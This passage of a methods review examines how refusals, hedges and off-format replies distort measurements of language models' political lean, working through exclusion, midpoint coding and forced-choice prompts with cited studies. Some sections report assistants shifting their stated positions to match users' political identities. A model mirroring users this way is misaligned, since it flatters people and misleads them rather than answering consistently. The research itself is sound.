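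The neutral answers explain most of this. A tuned model that supports a post in four of the prompts and is neutral in the fifth gives two different answers but never changes sides. Leaving out the neutral answer removes the disagreement. The tuned models gave many more neutral answers than their base versions in all three families, so leaving these answers out raises their agreement more. Both sets of agreement figures are valid. The figures with all answers measure whether a user would get the same reply however they worded the question, and those without neutral answers measure how often the model changes sides.

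These figures measure consistency, not political lean. A model could be perfectly consistent and lean left, right or neither way, so the table does not show how excluding responses would change a left-right gap. "Neutral" was also one of the options, unlike a refusal or an unreadable output. The study is still good evidence that a comparison between base and tuned models can change direction when researchers leave out a type of response that post-training makes more common.

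WorldPOLL also shows that non-answers can be excluded without a rule about them. For their main results, Osman and colleagues kept only posts on which a model's stance was stable across the multiple-choice prompts and two free-text tasks. In a test with the tuned Gemma model, requiring at least four of the five multiple-choice answers to agree removed 540 of 2,000 cases. Few neutral stances were stable across all the methods, so the published stances are nearly all support or opposition. A reader who saw only these results could easily underestimate how often the models stay neutral.

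### Dropping questions

Keeping only the questions that every model answered ensures that all the averages cover the same questions, but it can discard a lot of data. In the running example, if each of the 100 responses is to a different question, the base model's 60 answers and the tuned model's 40 could have anywhere from 0 to 40 questions in common.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used this rule in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, with questions from the European Social Survey, which asks people in 30 countries about their values and opinions. They put 53 questions to ten commercial models, 20 times each, and scored how close each model's usual answer was to the answers of about 50,000 people, with 1 for a perfect match. They then dropped the eight questions that at least one model had never answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never answered seven of the eight, which was enough to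 remove those seven for every model, including the five that had answered all 53.

Most of the dropped questions were about controversial topics or particular institutions. They included the two that human respondents skipped most often, which ask where the respondent stands on a left-right scale and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. The first is especially relevant to studies of political lean.

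The exclusion lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.607 to 0.581 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.695 to 0.699, so the difference between them grew by about a third, from 0.088 to 0.118. The researchers also resampled the models' answers many times, which changed the set of usable questions each time, and concluded that a model's absolute score does not mean much. Differences between groups of people, for instance by education or country, were stable. This is reassuring for their own study, which compares groups of people, but less so for comparing a base model with its tuned version, which depends on the models' scores.

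The share of data this rule removes rises quickly as more models are included. Amayuelas and colleagues found 790 refusals among about 74,000 texts, or roughly 1%. They grouped the texts by model, language and topic, and tried two ways of removing groups that contained a refusal. They lost 13.6% of the data when they dropped only the refusing model's group, and 71% when they dropped that combination of language and topic for all eleven models.

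### Dropping whole models

Some models give so little usable output that researchers leave them out. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) analysed models' predictions, made during the 2024 US presidential campaign, of how voters would rate the candidates. Three models, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4, did not give usable percentages for Kamala Harris, either because they refused or because their text did not fit the answer categories. All nine remaining models overestimated how favourably voters saw Harris.

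The researchers warn that the remaining models may be the ones most willing to make confident forecasts, and that this willingness could be associated with larger errors. Claude 3 Haiku also gave usable predictions for Donald Trump but not for Harris, so the two candidates' results come from slightly different sets of models. These are old models, and the study covers their forecasts of public opinion rather than their own positions, but the same selection can occur in a study of values. If researchers drop the tuned models that refuse most, their results will show only how post-training affects models that still answer political questions.

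A study can also exclude a model because of its refusals under a single version of the prompt. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) asked nine models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, in four languages and with three amounts of background information. In the main condition, which provided only a short summary in German, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time. Barmettler therefore left it out of the main analysis and examined its refusals across languages and conditions separately.

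### What the average of the given answers measures

Exclusion measures the lean of the answers that a model gives. If R is the number of right-wing answers and L the number of left-wing ones, the score is

A = (R − L) / (R + L)

which depends only on the ratio between the two. A model that answers ten questions and one that answers a thousand have the same score if their answers split the same way. This is the right measure for someone who wants to know which side a model tends to take when it takes one.

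A score that leaves out non-answers doesn't show which people or topics the model refuses to answer questions about. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, studied this in tests for social bias, which often discard refusals before scoring. They asked three small models questions about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example about renting a room to such a person. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Discarding the refusals removed this difference before scoring. In a second set of questions, which asked what action to take, Llama refused 1.76 times as often for North Koreans. A filter that didn't recognize "can't" with a curly apostrophe missed 20 refusals and put the ratio at 1.15.

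In the running example, the measured gap of −0.20 reflects a rise in the left-wing share of the given answers, from 60% in the base model to 70% in the tuned model. The tuned model gives fewer left-wing answers than the base model (28 compared with 36), but their share rises because right-wing answers fall by half, from 24 to 12.

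## Coding non-answers as neutral

Midpoint coding keeps every response in the average by giving each non-answer the centre value of the scale. On the scale from −1 to +1 the centre is 0, so both models in the running example now have 100 scores:

base model: (24 − 36 + 40 × 0) / 100 = −0.12

tuned model: (12 − 28 + 60 × 0) / 100 = −0.16

measured gap: −0.16 − (−0.12) = −0.04

The gap was −0.20 without the non-answers. The tuned model was still further to the left, but many researchers would report a gap this small as no difference.

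Let c again be coverage and A the average of the given answers, and let m be the midpoint of the scale. The score S under midpoint coding then satisfies

S − m = c(A − m)

so the distance between the given answers and the midpoint shrinks in proportion to coverage. Here m is 0, which gives 0.6 × (−0.20) = −0.12 for the base model and 0.4 × (−0.40) = −0.16 for the tuned one. A model that answers less often looks more moderate, even if the answers it does give are as one-sided as before.

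The gap therefore mixes a difference in lean with a difference in coverage, and simple algebra separates them:

gap = (average of the two coverages) × (A_T − A_B) + (average of A_T and A_B) × (c_T − c_B)

In the example, the gap is 0.5 × (−0.20) + (−0.30) × (−0.20) = −0.10 + 0.06 = −0.04. The tuned model's more left-wing answers contribute −0.10, and its lower coverage cancels more than half of that. If the tuned model had answered only 40 items with the same 70–30 split, its score would have been −0.16 and the gap zero. With even fewer answers, it would have appeared to move right.

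If the non-answers would have averaged M as answers, exclusion is accurate when M equals A, the average of the actual answers, and midpoint coding is accurate when M equals 0. The tuned model scores −0.40 under exclusion and −0.16 under midpoint coding. If its 60 non-answers would have averaged −0.10, its full average would be −0.22, which is closer to the midpoint-coded score. If they would have averaged −0.30, the full average would be −0.34, which is closer to the score under exclusion.

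Midpoint coding also makes the result look more precise. The standard error of the gap falls from about 0.19 to about 0.10 because the calculation treats 100 non-answers across the two models as observed zeros. The extra precision is false if those zeros are guesses about missing answers.

### A midpoint that respondents cannot choose

Timoneda describes the midpoint as the typical score for a refusal. Researchers use it even when the questionnaire has no neutral option. Besides the Swiss referendums, Barmettler gave models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The politicians could choose only from four options, scored 0, 25, 75 and 100. Barmettler entered 50 when a model's response matched none of them.

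This value has an odd effect on the study's measure of agreement, which depends on the squared difference between two answers. A score of 50 is never more than 50 points from a politician's answer, so agreement on that question is at least

100 × (1 − 50² / 100²) = 75%

A model that answered nothing would therefore have at least 75% agreement with every member of parliament, from the far left to the far right. Answering "no" where a politician answered "yes" would give 0% agreement on that question.

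Barmettler limited the problem by dropping the four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, one of which had refused 83.6%. For the 66 models in the analysis, midpoint coding could move scores towards the centre by roughly a quarter at most. The main Smartvote result, that the models cluster to the left of the parliament's centre, held with every other substitute value Barmettler tried. Trying other values is a useful check when few answers are missing, but it would be less reassuring for a tuned model that answers 40% of the items, since the substitute value would make up most of its score.

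### Support, neutral and oppose

In three-way coding, a judge labels each response "support", "neutral" or "oppose". If the researcher scores these labels +1, 0 and −1 and averages them, this is equivalent to midpoint coding. Publishing the share of responses with each label is more informative, because readers can then distinguish a model that is mostly neutral from one that supports and opposes equally often. They still can't tell which kinds of response were labeled "neutral".

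Bhatia and colleagues use this coding in their study of how values change during post-training. They selected 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and sampled five responses to each question at many points during training. The judge model, GPT-4o, estimated the probability of each of the three labels for every response. Its instructions define a neutral response as one that takes neither side or avoids expressing a stance, so a refusal and a balanced essay get the same label.

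Two of the researchers checked 100 of the judge's classifications and agreed with 92%. A second judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases. These checks suggest the judges applied the definition consistently, but they can't show whether a neutral response was a refusal or a discussion.

The small Llama 3 model's neutrality on immigration rose by 0.38 after training on WildChat, and nearly all of the rise came within the first 9% of the training steps. To find out why, the researchers classified the parts of WildChat on the same topics as their questions and found that 72.3% of this material was neutral. In a random sample of 500 neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions.

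So the model learned neutrality from examples that were mostly refusals. If its own neutral responses had the same mix, refusals would account for about 0.24 of the 0.38 increase. This is only a rough guess, because the 62% figure covers all topics and describes the training data, not the model's responses. Still, it may be largely a mistake to read "more neutral on immigration" as "more balanced on immigration".

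The judge also had no label for off-format text. The word "Response:" at the end of the base-model prompts makes an answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. If a base model continued with more questions about immigration, the text would neither support nor oppose immigration, so the judge would probably have labelled it "neutral". This is an inference from the judge's instructions, since the study does not report how much off-format text there was.

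In the running example, three-way coding would give these results:

| | Left | Neutral | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Tuned model | 28% | 60% | 12% |

All the base model's neutral responses are off-format text, and all the tuned model's are hedges or refusals. If only the 20-percentage-point rise in the neutral share is reported, this looks like a moderate increase in something the base model already did. A similar replacement could also occur with no change in the neutral share. For example, the neutral share barely changed after training on Alpaca, but coherent neutral replies could have replaced off-format ones.

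Much of an apparent change in values under three-way coding can be a change in how often the model takes sides. Bhatia and colleagues also trained fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset. With one training method, the support share on climate action rose by 0.27, and nearly all of that came from the neutral share, which fell by 0.24, while the oppose share fell by 0.03. Post-training can also move responses into the neutral category, as the rising neutral shares in WorldPOLL suggest, and midpoint coding would then show a shift towards the centre.

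### Different scores for hedges, refusals and off-format text

A researcher may think that a balanced discussion deserves the midpoint but that a refusal expresses no position at all. A mixed rule gives hedges a score of 0 and leaves out refusals and off-format text:

base model: (24 − 36) / 60 = −0.20

tuned model: (12 − 28 + 40 × 0) / 80 = −0.20

The gap is now zero. When the tuned model answers, it leans further left than the base model, but coding its 40 hedges as neutral exactly cancels the difference in the averages.

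In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) used a rule of this kind before the Swedish election of September 2026. They had six chat models write essays, speeches, letters and other texts about 107 policy proposals. A judge model either marked each text as a refusal or rated its stance on a five-point scale from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2), with "neutral/ambivalent" at 0. They left refusals out of the averages and reported refusal rates separately.

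One proposal was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Of the 77 texts that Grok 4.3 produced in response to neutrally worded requests, 11 were entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. The other three were refusals. Its score was

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

Scoring the refusals at 0 would hardly change this (−0.44), but leaving out the neutral texts as well would move it to −0.69. Refusals made up only 0.9% of the study's texts, so the treatment of neutral texts affects its results far more.

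OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 9 for Grok. Bruinsma and colleagues show the effect by comparing the models on both correlation and distance, which is how far apart their scores are. Correlation measures whether two models favour and oppose the same proposals relative to their own averages, and it does not change if all of one model's scores shrink by the same factor. OpenAI's model had the largest average distance from the others (0.43 on the scale from −2 to +2), but its correlation with them was fairly high (0.77). Grok was less distant (0.35) and less correlated (0.63). OpenAI's model therefore differed from the others mainly in how often it took a side, while Grok differed mainly in which sides it took. A study of base and tuned models could make the same comparison across questionnaire items.

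The Swedish study's neutral category also includes text that is unclear. If a judge put the base model's off-format responses there, the running example would give yet another result. These are the gaps under several combinations:

| Hedges | Refusals | Off-format text | Base model | Tuned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Left out | Left out | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0 | Left out | 0 | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
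| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| 0 | Left out | Left out | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | Left out | −0.20 | −0.16 | +0.04 |

The last row treats refusals and hedges as neutral but discards the base model's unusable text. This is easy to justify, because a refusal is at least a reply to the question. It is also the only rule in the table that moves the tuned model to the right of the base model. The statement "neutral responses were scored as zero" in a methods section would fit four of the five rows.

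### An audit that scored refusals both ways

Timoneda's study, from September 2026, is the clearest published test of midpoint coding because it reports its results both with refusals excluded and with refusals coded at the midpoint. Timoneda mainly examined whether AI assistants adapt their political answers to the user, and preregistered the design by depositing a public plan of the data collection and main analyses in advance.

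The six assistants were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Google's Gemma 4. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with scripted users. In most of them, the user first revealed a randomly assigned political identity over seven messages, for example by saying that abortion is murder or that it is a matter for a woman and her doctor. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Other conversations were about Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. In a control condition, the user asked the question without revealing anything first.

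Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first decided whether each response took a position. They used the broad rubric, under which a neutral overview is a refusal. They counted a middle position as an answer if the assistant presented it as its own view, for instance by saying that both sides have real merit. They then scored the answers from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. The judges agreed on 93.9% of the classifications, and Timoneda left the disputed responses out of the main analysis. Both judges were also among the assistants tested, but the main results held with either judge alone.

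Timoneda numbered the user identities on abortion from −2 (strongly conservative) to +2 (strongly liberal) and fitted a straight line to the assistant's scores. The slope of this line, the *mirroring slope*, is the average change in the assistant's position for each step in the user's identity, after allowing for how often the user had pressed for an answer. A slope of zero means that the assistant's position did not follow the user's. DeepSeek's slope of 1.53 implies that its answers to strongly conservative and strongly liberal users, four steps apart, differed by about six points on the ten-point scale.

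For the main results, Timoneda treated refusals as missing. An appendix repeats the calculation with every refusal scored at 5:

| Assistant and topic | Refusals | Slope without refusals | Slope with refusals at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, abortion | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek, abortion | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral, abortion | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Grok, abortion | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude, abortion | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
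| Grok, Catalan independence | 70% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Gemma, climate change | 16% | 0.20 | 0.69 |

On abortion, counting refusals as 5, the neutral score, instead of as missing sharply lowered the slopes of the assistants that refused most but barely changed GPT's. DeepSeek appears to adapt strongly to its users if refusals are treated as missing, but only a little if they count as 5. Gemma is absent from the abortion results because it refused every time.

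The formula from the start of this section explains the fall. For a group of users u, let c(u) be the share of their questions that the assistant answers and A(u) the average of those answers. With refusals at 5, the group's average is

5 + c(u) × (A(u) − 5)

If a model answers equally often for all groups, coding its non-answers as neutral shrinks the slope in proportion to how often it answers. DeepSeek answered about 24% of the time, so a slope of 1.53 would shrink to about 0.37 (0.24 × 1.53), close to the published 0.36.

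Coding non-answers as neutral raised Gemma's slope on climate change because Gemma answered nearly every question from users who accepted the scientific evidence but only a little over half of those from sceptics. The answers it gave were almost the same for both groups. On a scale where 10 means that climate change is serious and mainly caused by humans, they averaged 9.47 for strong sceptics and 10 for users who strongly accepted the evidence. Scoring the missing answers as 5 lowers the sceptics' average to roughly 7.5 and leaves the other group's near 10. Gemma then seems to tell sceptics that the evidence is weaker, although in most of the missing cases it had declined to take a position.

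Grok's results on Catalan independence show that the slope alone can mislead. The two ways of treating refusals give nearly the same slope, 0.46 and 0.47, but the slopes reflect different behaviour. When Grok answered, it opposed independence whoever was asking, though less firmly with some users than with others. It answered 56% of the questions from strong opponents of independence and 5% of those from strong supporters. With refusals scored as 5, the averages for these two groups are about 3.0 and 4.9, mostly because Grok refused the supporters much more often. A researcher who checks a result by recoding the non-answers should therefore also look at coverage in each group.

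Some of these slopes rest on few answers (only 65 for Claude on abortion), and Timoneda calculates separately how far the refusals could have changed the slopes. The same arithmetic applies when comparing a base model with its tuned version. If their coverage differs, midpoint coding will turn part of that difference into an apparent difference in stance. All six assistants are post-trained, so the audit can't show how large this effect would be.

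### What a reader takes from a non-answer

The best argument for midpoint coding is that someone who asks about abortion, for example, and receives the case for each side has read something close to the centre, whatever the model's reason for not choosing. A study of how chatbots might influence voters can reasonably score that response as central. If the study excluded such responses, it would describe the chatbot using only the minority of its replies that take a side.

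Timoneda's hand-coded data support this argument. In a pilot, Timoneda had scored 700 responses about abortion from an earlier GPT model on the scale from 0 to 10. The two judge models later excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had placed 550 of these at the midpoint or just on the liberal side of it, giving 347 a 5 and 203 a 6. The other five got a 7.

Timoneda's average for all 700 responses was about 5.7. Keeping the scores for the 145 responses that took a position and giving the rest a 5 produces an average of 5.4, whereas leaving the rest out produces 7.0. Midpoint coding is therefore much more accurate in this case for a researcher who wants to know what users read. Its average is slightly too low because the non-answers averaged 5.4, not 5.

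The evidence, though, comes from only one coder, one topic and one model, which produced no arguments for restricting abortion. The coder judged what each text expressed, which may differ from what an ordinary user would conclude.

An assistant may also refuse after revealing a leaning. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the assistants' replies to users' opening statements about abortion, before the users asked for the assistant's view. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. It then refused to answer about three-quarters of the direct questions. Scoring those refusals as a neutral 5 would misrepresent what the users had read.

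The argument is weaker for some scales than for others. On Timoneda's abortion scale, 5 means that abortion should be legal with meaningful limits, a definite policy that many people on both sides reject. On the climate scale, 5 means that accepting and doubting the science are equally credible. Few readers would take "I'd rather not give an opinion" to mean that. When a question has a well-established answer, the midpoint is a controversial position, and a researcher who assigns it to a refusal makes a strong claim about the model.

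The argument from what readers receive does not justify coding off-format text as neutral. A person who asks a base model about taxes and receives three more survey questions has not read a moderate view on taxes. A researcher who relies on this argument should therefore apply midpoint coding to hedges and perhaps to refusals, but not to off-format text. In the running example, the gap is then 0.00 or +0.04, depending on whether refusals are included.

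### Three systems with the same average

Timoneda describes three very different systems that would all average 5 on abortion. One refuses every question, one always gives the same balanced answer, and one agrees with whoever is asking. The scores below are invented to fit that description:

| User | Always refuses | Always balanced | Follows the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly conservative | 5 (refusal) | 5 | 1 |
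| Moderately conservative | 5 (refusal) | 5 | 3 |
| Undecided | 5 (refusal) | 5 | 5 |
| Moderately liberal | 5 (refusal) | 5 | 7 |
| Strongly liberal | 5 (refusal) | 5 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mirroring slope | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Midpoint coding causes only part of this confusion. The system that follows the user has no non-answers, so its average would be 5 however non-answers were coded. That average is misleading because it combines different users, four of whom received a one-sided answer. Midpoint coding does make the refusing system indistinguishable from the balanced one. This may be acceptable for a study of what users read, but not for a study of what post-training teaches a model.

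Scoring refusals as neutral can hide a large change in a model's answers. Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals scored as 5, the average fell from 5.10 to 4.72, a small move towards restriction. Among responses that took a position, the average for strongly liberal users fell from 9.2 to 4.4. Grok 4.3 had almost stopped agreeing with liberal users but still gave conservative answers to conservative users. The overall average changed little because both versions refused most of the time and each refusal counted as a 5.

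The same problem arises with an ordinary questionnaire, which has no user identities. Under midpoint coding, a base model scores 0 if it produces only off-format text, or if it consistently takes left-wing positions on half the items and right-wing positions on the other half. A tuned model that refuses every item also scores 0, so the measured gap between the two models would be zero in either case.

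## Forcing the model to choose an option

Researchers can try to prevent non-answers by making the model choose one of the listed options, rather than excluding non-answers or coding them as the midpoint afterward. They may add an instruction to choose, remove the neutral or "don't know" option, or ignore the model's text and compare the probabilities it assigns to the option labels. If forcing works, nearly every question yields a score, and the researcher needs no rule for missing answers.

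In the running example, the result depends on what the models would choose if forced, so it requires an assumption. Suppose that the answers both models already gave stay the same. The base model's 40 off-format responses become 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing answers, as they would on average if it picked at random. The tuned model's 60 hedges and refusals become 28 left-wing and 32 right-wing answers. Then

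base model: ((24 + 20) − (36 + 20)) / 100 = −0.12

tuned model: ((12 + 32) − (28 + 28)) / 100 = −0.12

measured gap: 0.00

Forcing makes post-training look as if it changed nothing, because both models now give 56 left-wing and 44 right-wing answers. These totals hide a difference within the tuned model's answers. Of those it volunteered, 70% were left-wing, compared with 47% of those it was forced to give. A researcher who asks every question both with and without forcing can report the two groups separately, and can also check whether forcing changed the answers that the model had volunteered, as it often does.

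### Instructions to choose

Forced-choice prompts were standard in early studies of models' politics. Of the twelve Political Compass papers that Röttger and colleagues reviewed in February 2024, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four options, though several did not publish the exact wording. Some presented forcing as a way to uncover a model's true biases, while others treated it as a practical necessity.

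Röttger and colleagues measured the effect of forcing by repeating their unforced test of ten tuned models with four increasingly forceful additions to the prompt. The first was "Only answer with the label", and the second also told the model that it had to pick an option. The third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would also die.

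| Models | Valid answers without forcing | Effect of the forcing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with all four |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | Worked best with the mildest |
| Llama 2, three sizes | 6.5% to 45.2% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with threats |
| GPT-3.5, two versions | None, and 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Worked best with the mildest |
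| GPT-4, two versions | None | Few or no valid answers |

No model gave more than 75.8% valid answers without forcing, and four gave none. Most of these models therefore needed some forcing to produce a usable score. But stronger wording did not reliably produce more answers. It got more from one version of GPT-3.5 but made the Llama 2 models stop answering. Forcing is meant to reduce differences in coverage between models, but a single forcing prompt can still leave two models with very different coverage.

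These models are now old, but later studies have found a similar need for forcing. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey. The models rarely returned a valid label without forcing, but an average of 96% of responses were valid when the prompt told them to pick an option and answer only with its label. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used the instruction "Only give one choice" with seven models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Between 0.3% and 1.8% of the English responses were unusable, but every model had a high rate of unusable responses in Persian.

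High average compliance can also hide failures on particular topics. Rupprecht and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B gave no answer on the scale for 91.3% of their questions about elections, despite the forcing prompt. Adding an emotional appeal not to refuse had little effect on the larger models or slightly reduced their refusals, but it increased refusals on most topics for Qwen2.5 and another Chinese model, Yi 1.5.

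Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, compared three levels of forcing on a different kind of task. They asked 16 open models to label texts, for instance by how offensive they were, as a person of a given race, religion or gender would. On the offensiveness task, Gemma 2 9B refused 40% of unforced prompts and Qwen1.5 32B refused 52%. Across all three levels, their average refusal rates were 13% and 17%, about a third as high. Each level had a similar number of prompts, so the instruction to answer only with the label must have removed almost all of these refusals. Llama 2 13B refused 74% of unforced prompts but 87% overall, so forcing seems to have made it refuse more.

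With a base model, an instruction such as "Only answer with the label" helps only if it makes a label a likely continuation of the document.

### Forced answers change with the wording

Röttger and colleagues also tested whether small changes to a forced-choice prompt affect the answers. They took the two models that had complied best, Mistral 7B v0.1 and GPT-3.5, and asked for the model's opinion in ten nearly equivalent ways. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 to +10, Mistral scored −3.6 when asked for its "perspective" on the statements and −6.0 when asked how it "perceives" them. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 with one wording and −3.2 with a similar one. For each model, the two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own chart for the 2020 US election.

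GPT-3.5 and Mistral both stayed in the left-wing libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings of the prompt. But GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral to 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view".

The researchers then replaced the multiple-choice format with writing tasks, such as a blog post about the statement. They still told the models to take a clear stance, so the models still had to pick a side. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in the written one, and Mistral did the same on 23. No statement changed from mostly disagree to mostly agree. On economic statements, about two-thirds of the changes were from a left-wing position to a right-wing one.

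Since every change was from agreement to disagreement, the format seems to have affected the answers. The models may have tended to agree when choosing from a list of options, or to argue against the statement when writing an essay. Either tendency shifts the political score unless agreement counts as left-wing and right-wing equally often. If the base and tuned models differ in these tendencies, a forced-choice test can show a political gap between them that comes only from that difference.

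*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also reports that prompt wording and further fine-tuning significantly change scores on the test, while settings such as the randomness of the output may matter little. Repeating a question at different levels of randomness would therefore not reveal the main source of instability.

### Removing the neutral option

A questionnaire can force a choice without any extra instruction if it offers no neutral answer. The Political Compass Test does this, as do many studies that ask models to compare two things. The influential *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks a model which of two states of the world it would prefer and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". The researchers present each pair in both orders, in case the model favors one position, and combine many such choices into a map of the model's preferences.

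*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested how much such results depend on the lack of a neutral option by asking GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the answers implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, as *Utility Engineering* had also found. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued them equally.

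The two results may be compatible. A model may slightly favor one country but show it only when it cannot say that the lives are equal. But a forced comparison records a near-tie the same way as a strong preference. Many near-ties that favor the same country can produce a clear ranking, and a reader would probably overestimate how strongly the model holds it.

Models often report no clear preference when they are allowed to. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned all of these answers into preferences for one value over the other.

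Mahajan and colleagues then checked how well a model's ranking of 16 abstract values matched the values it favoured in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. When they forced a choice in both tasks, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When they allowed neutral answers about the abstract values and excluded those answers, but still forced a choice in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forcing the abstract comparisons had evidently added a lot of noise. But the forced choices in the dilemmas did match the abstract preferences the model expressed when it could answer neutrally, so forcing doesn't always produce meaningless answers.

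Allowing neutral answers in both tasks didn't improve the match further. For many models the correlation fell to around zero or below, because so few choices remained that the rankings were unreliable. Adding a neutral option shows more accurately how often the model takes a side, but it may leave too little data to compare the sides.

### Opinion floating

Surveys often offer both a middle option, such as "neither agree nor disagree", and a separate "don't know". People without an opinion divide between the two. If the survey drops "don't know", many of them choose the middle option, a shift known as opinion floating. This has much the same effect as midpoint coding, except that the respondent, not the researcher, turns the non-answer into a middle score.

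Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested for opinion floating in base models and their tuned versions. They took 126 American survey questions with a middle option and asked each of them with and without "don't know", collecting 50 valid answers per version. The table gives the change in the share of middle answers when "don't know" was absent, in percentage points:

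| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +4.3 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| Tuned | −1.3 | −0.2 | +1.6 |

Random answering could explain why the base models seem to behave more like people here than the tuned ones do. A model that picks evenly among five options chooses the middle one 20% of the time, or 16.7% with "don't know" as a sixth option, so removing "don't know" raises the figure by 3.3 points. The base models' figures are all within about a point of this, so they are weak evidence that these models had no opinion and moved to the centre. The tuned models' first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's is −11.9 points, opposite to the human pattern.

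Rupprecht and colleagues repeated the test with nine newer tuned models. When they removed the "don't know" option, the share of responses with no answer on the scale fell from 40% to 6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 19% to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Both models' remaining answers moved slightly towards the centre. Answers from larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, barely moved, and no model showed opinion floating consistently across the scales. The study did not include base models, so it does not show whether they behave the same way.

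A four-point scale like the Political Compass Test's has no middle option for answers to move to. Tjuatja and colleagues also removed the middle option from their questions and measured the change in the share of mild answers, the ones on either side of the middle. Random answering would raise this share by 10 percentage points, from two options in five to two in four. It rose by 20 to 26 points for the three tuned Llama 2 models, and changed by +1.1, −3.5 and +12.2 points for the base models. Forced non-answers from a tuned model may therefore often become mild agreement or disagreement. A scoring rule that records only whether the model agreed or disagreed would treat these as equal to strong opinions, while the official Political Compass scoring would give them less weight.

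### Reading option probabilities instead of text

Forcing can also take place entirely in the scoring. Instead of generating a reply, researchers can look up how probable the model makes each token that stands for an option. If p(a) is the probability of option a and the options are o₁ to oₖ, the usual score is

q(a) = p(a) / (p(o₁) + p(o₂) + … + p(oₖ))

Dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options makes their shares add up to 1, but it discards the probability of everything else. Suppose a model gives "A" (agree) a probability of 0.03 and "B" (disagree) a probability of 0.02. The result is 0.03 / 0.05 = 60% for agreeing and 40% for disagreeing. The other 95% of the probability belongs to tokens such as "As" or "I", which may begin a refusal or an essay. A model that gave "A" 0.60 and "B" 0.40 would have the same result.

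This is the same calculation as leaving out non-answers. If the researcher sampled 100 replies from the first model, about three would begin with "A", two with "B" and 95 with something else, and dropping the 95 would give the same 60–40 split. However, someone reading the replies could see the 95 that were dropped. If agreeing is right-wing, the score is +0.20, but it would be +0.01 if the missing 95% were counted as neutral.

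*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) uses this procedure, discarding every token that doesn't represent "yes" or "no". For example, it discards "As" from a reply that begins "As an AI model I cannot". *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also uses first-token probabilities, to score the Political Compass Test. The researchers listed the options in both orders, averaged the results and took the most probable option. Averaging the two orders guards against a preference for certain letters or positions, but it doesn't show whether the model was likely to choose any of the options.

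### When the label and the written answer disagree

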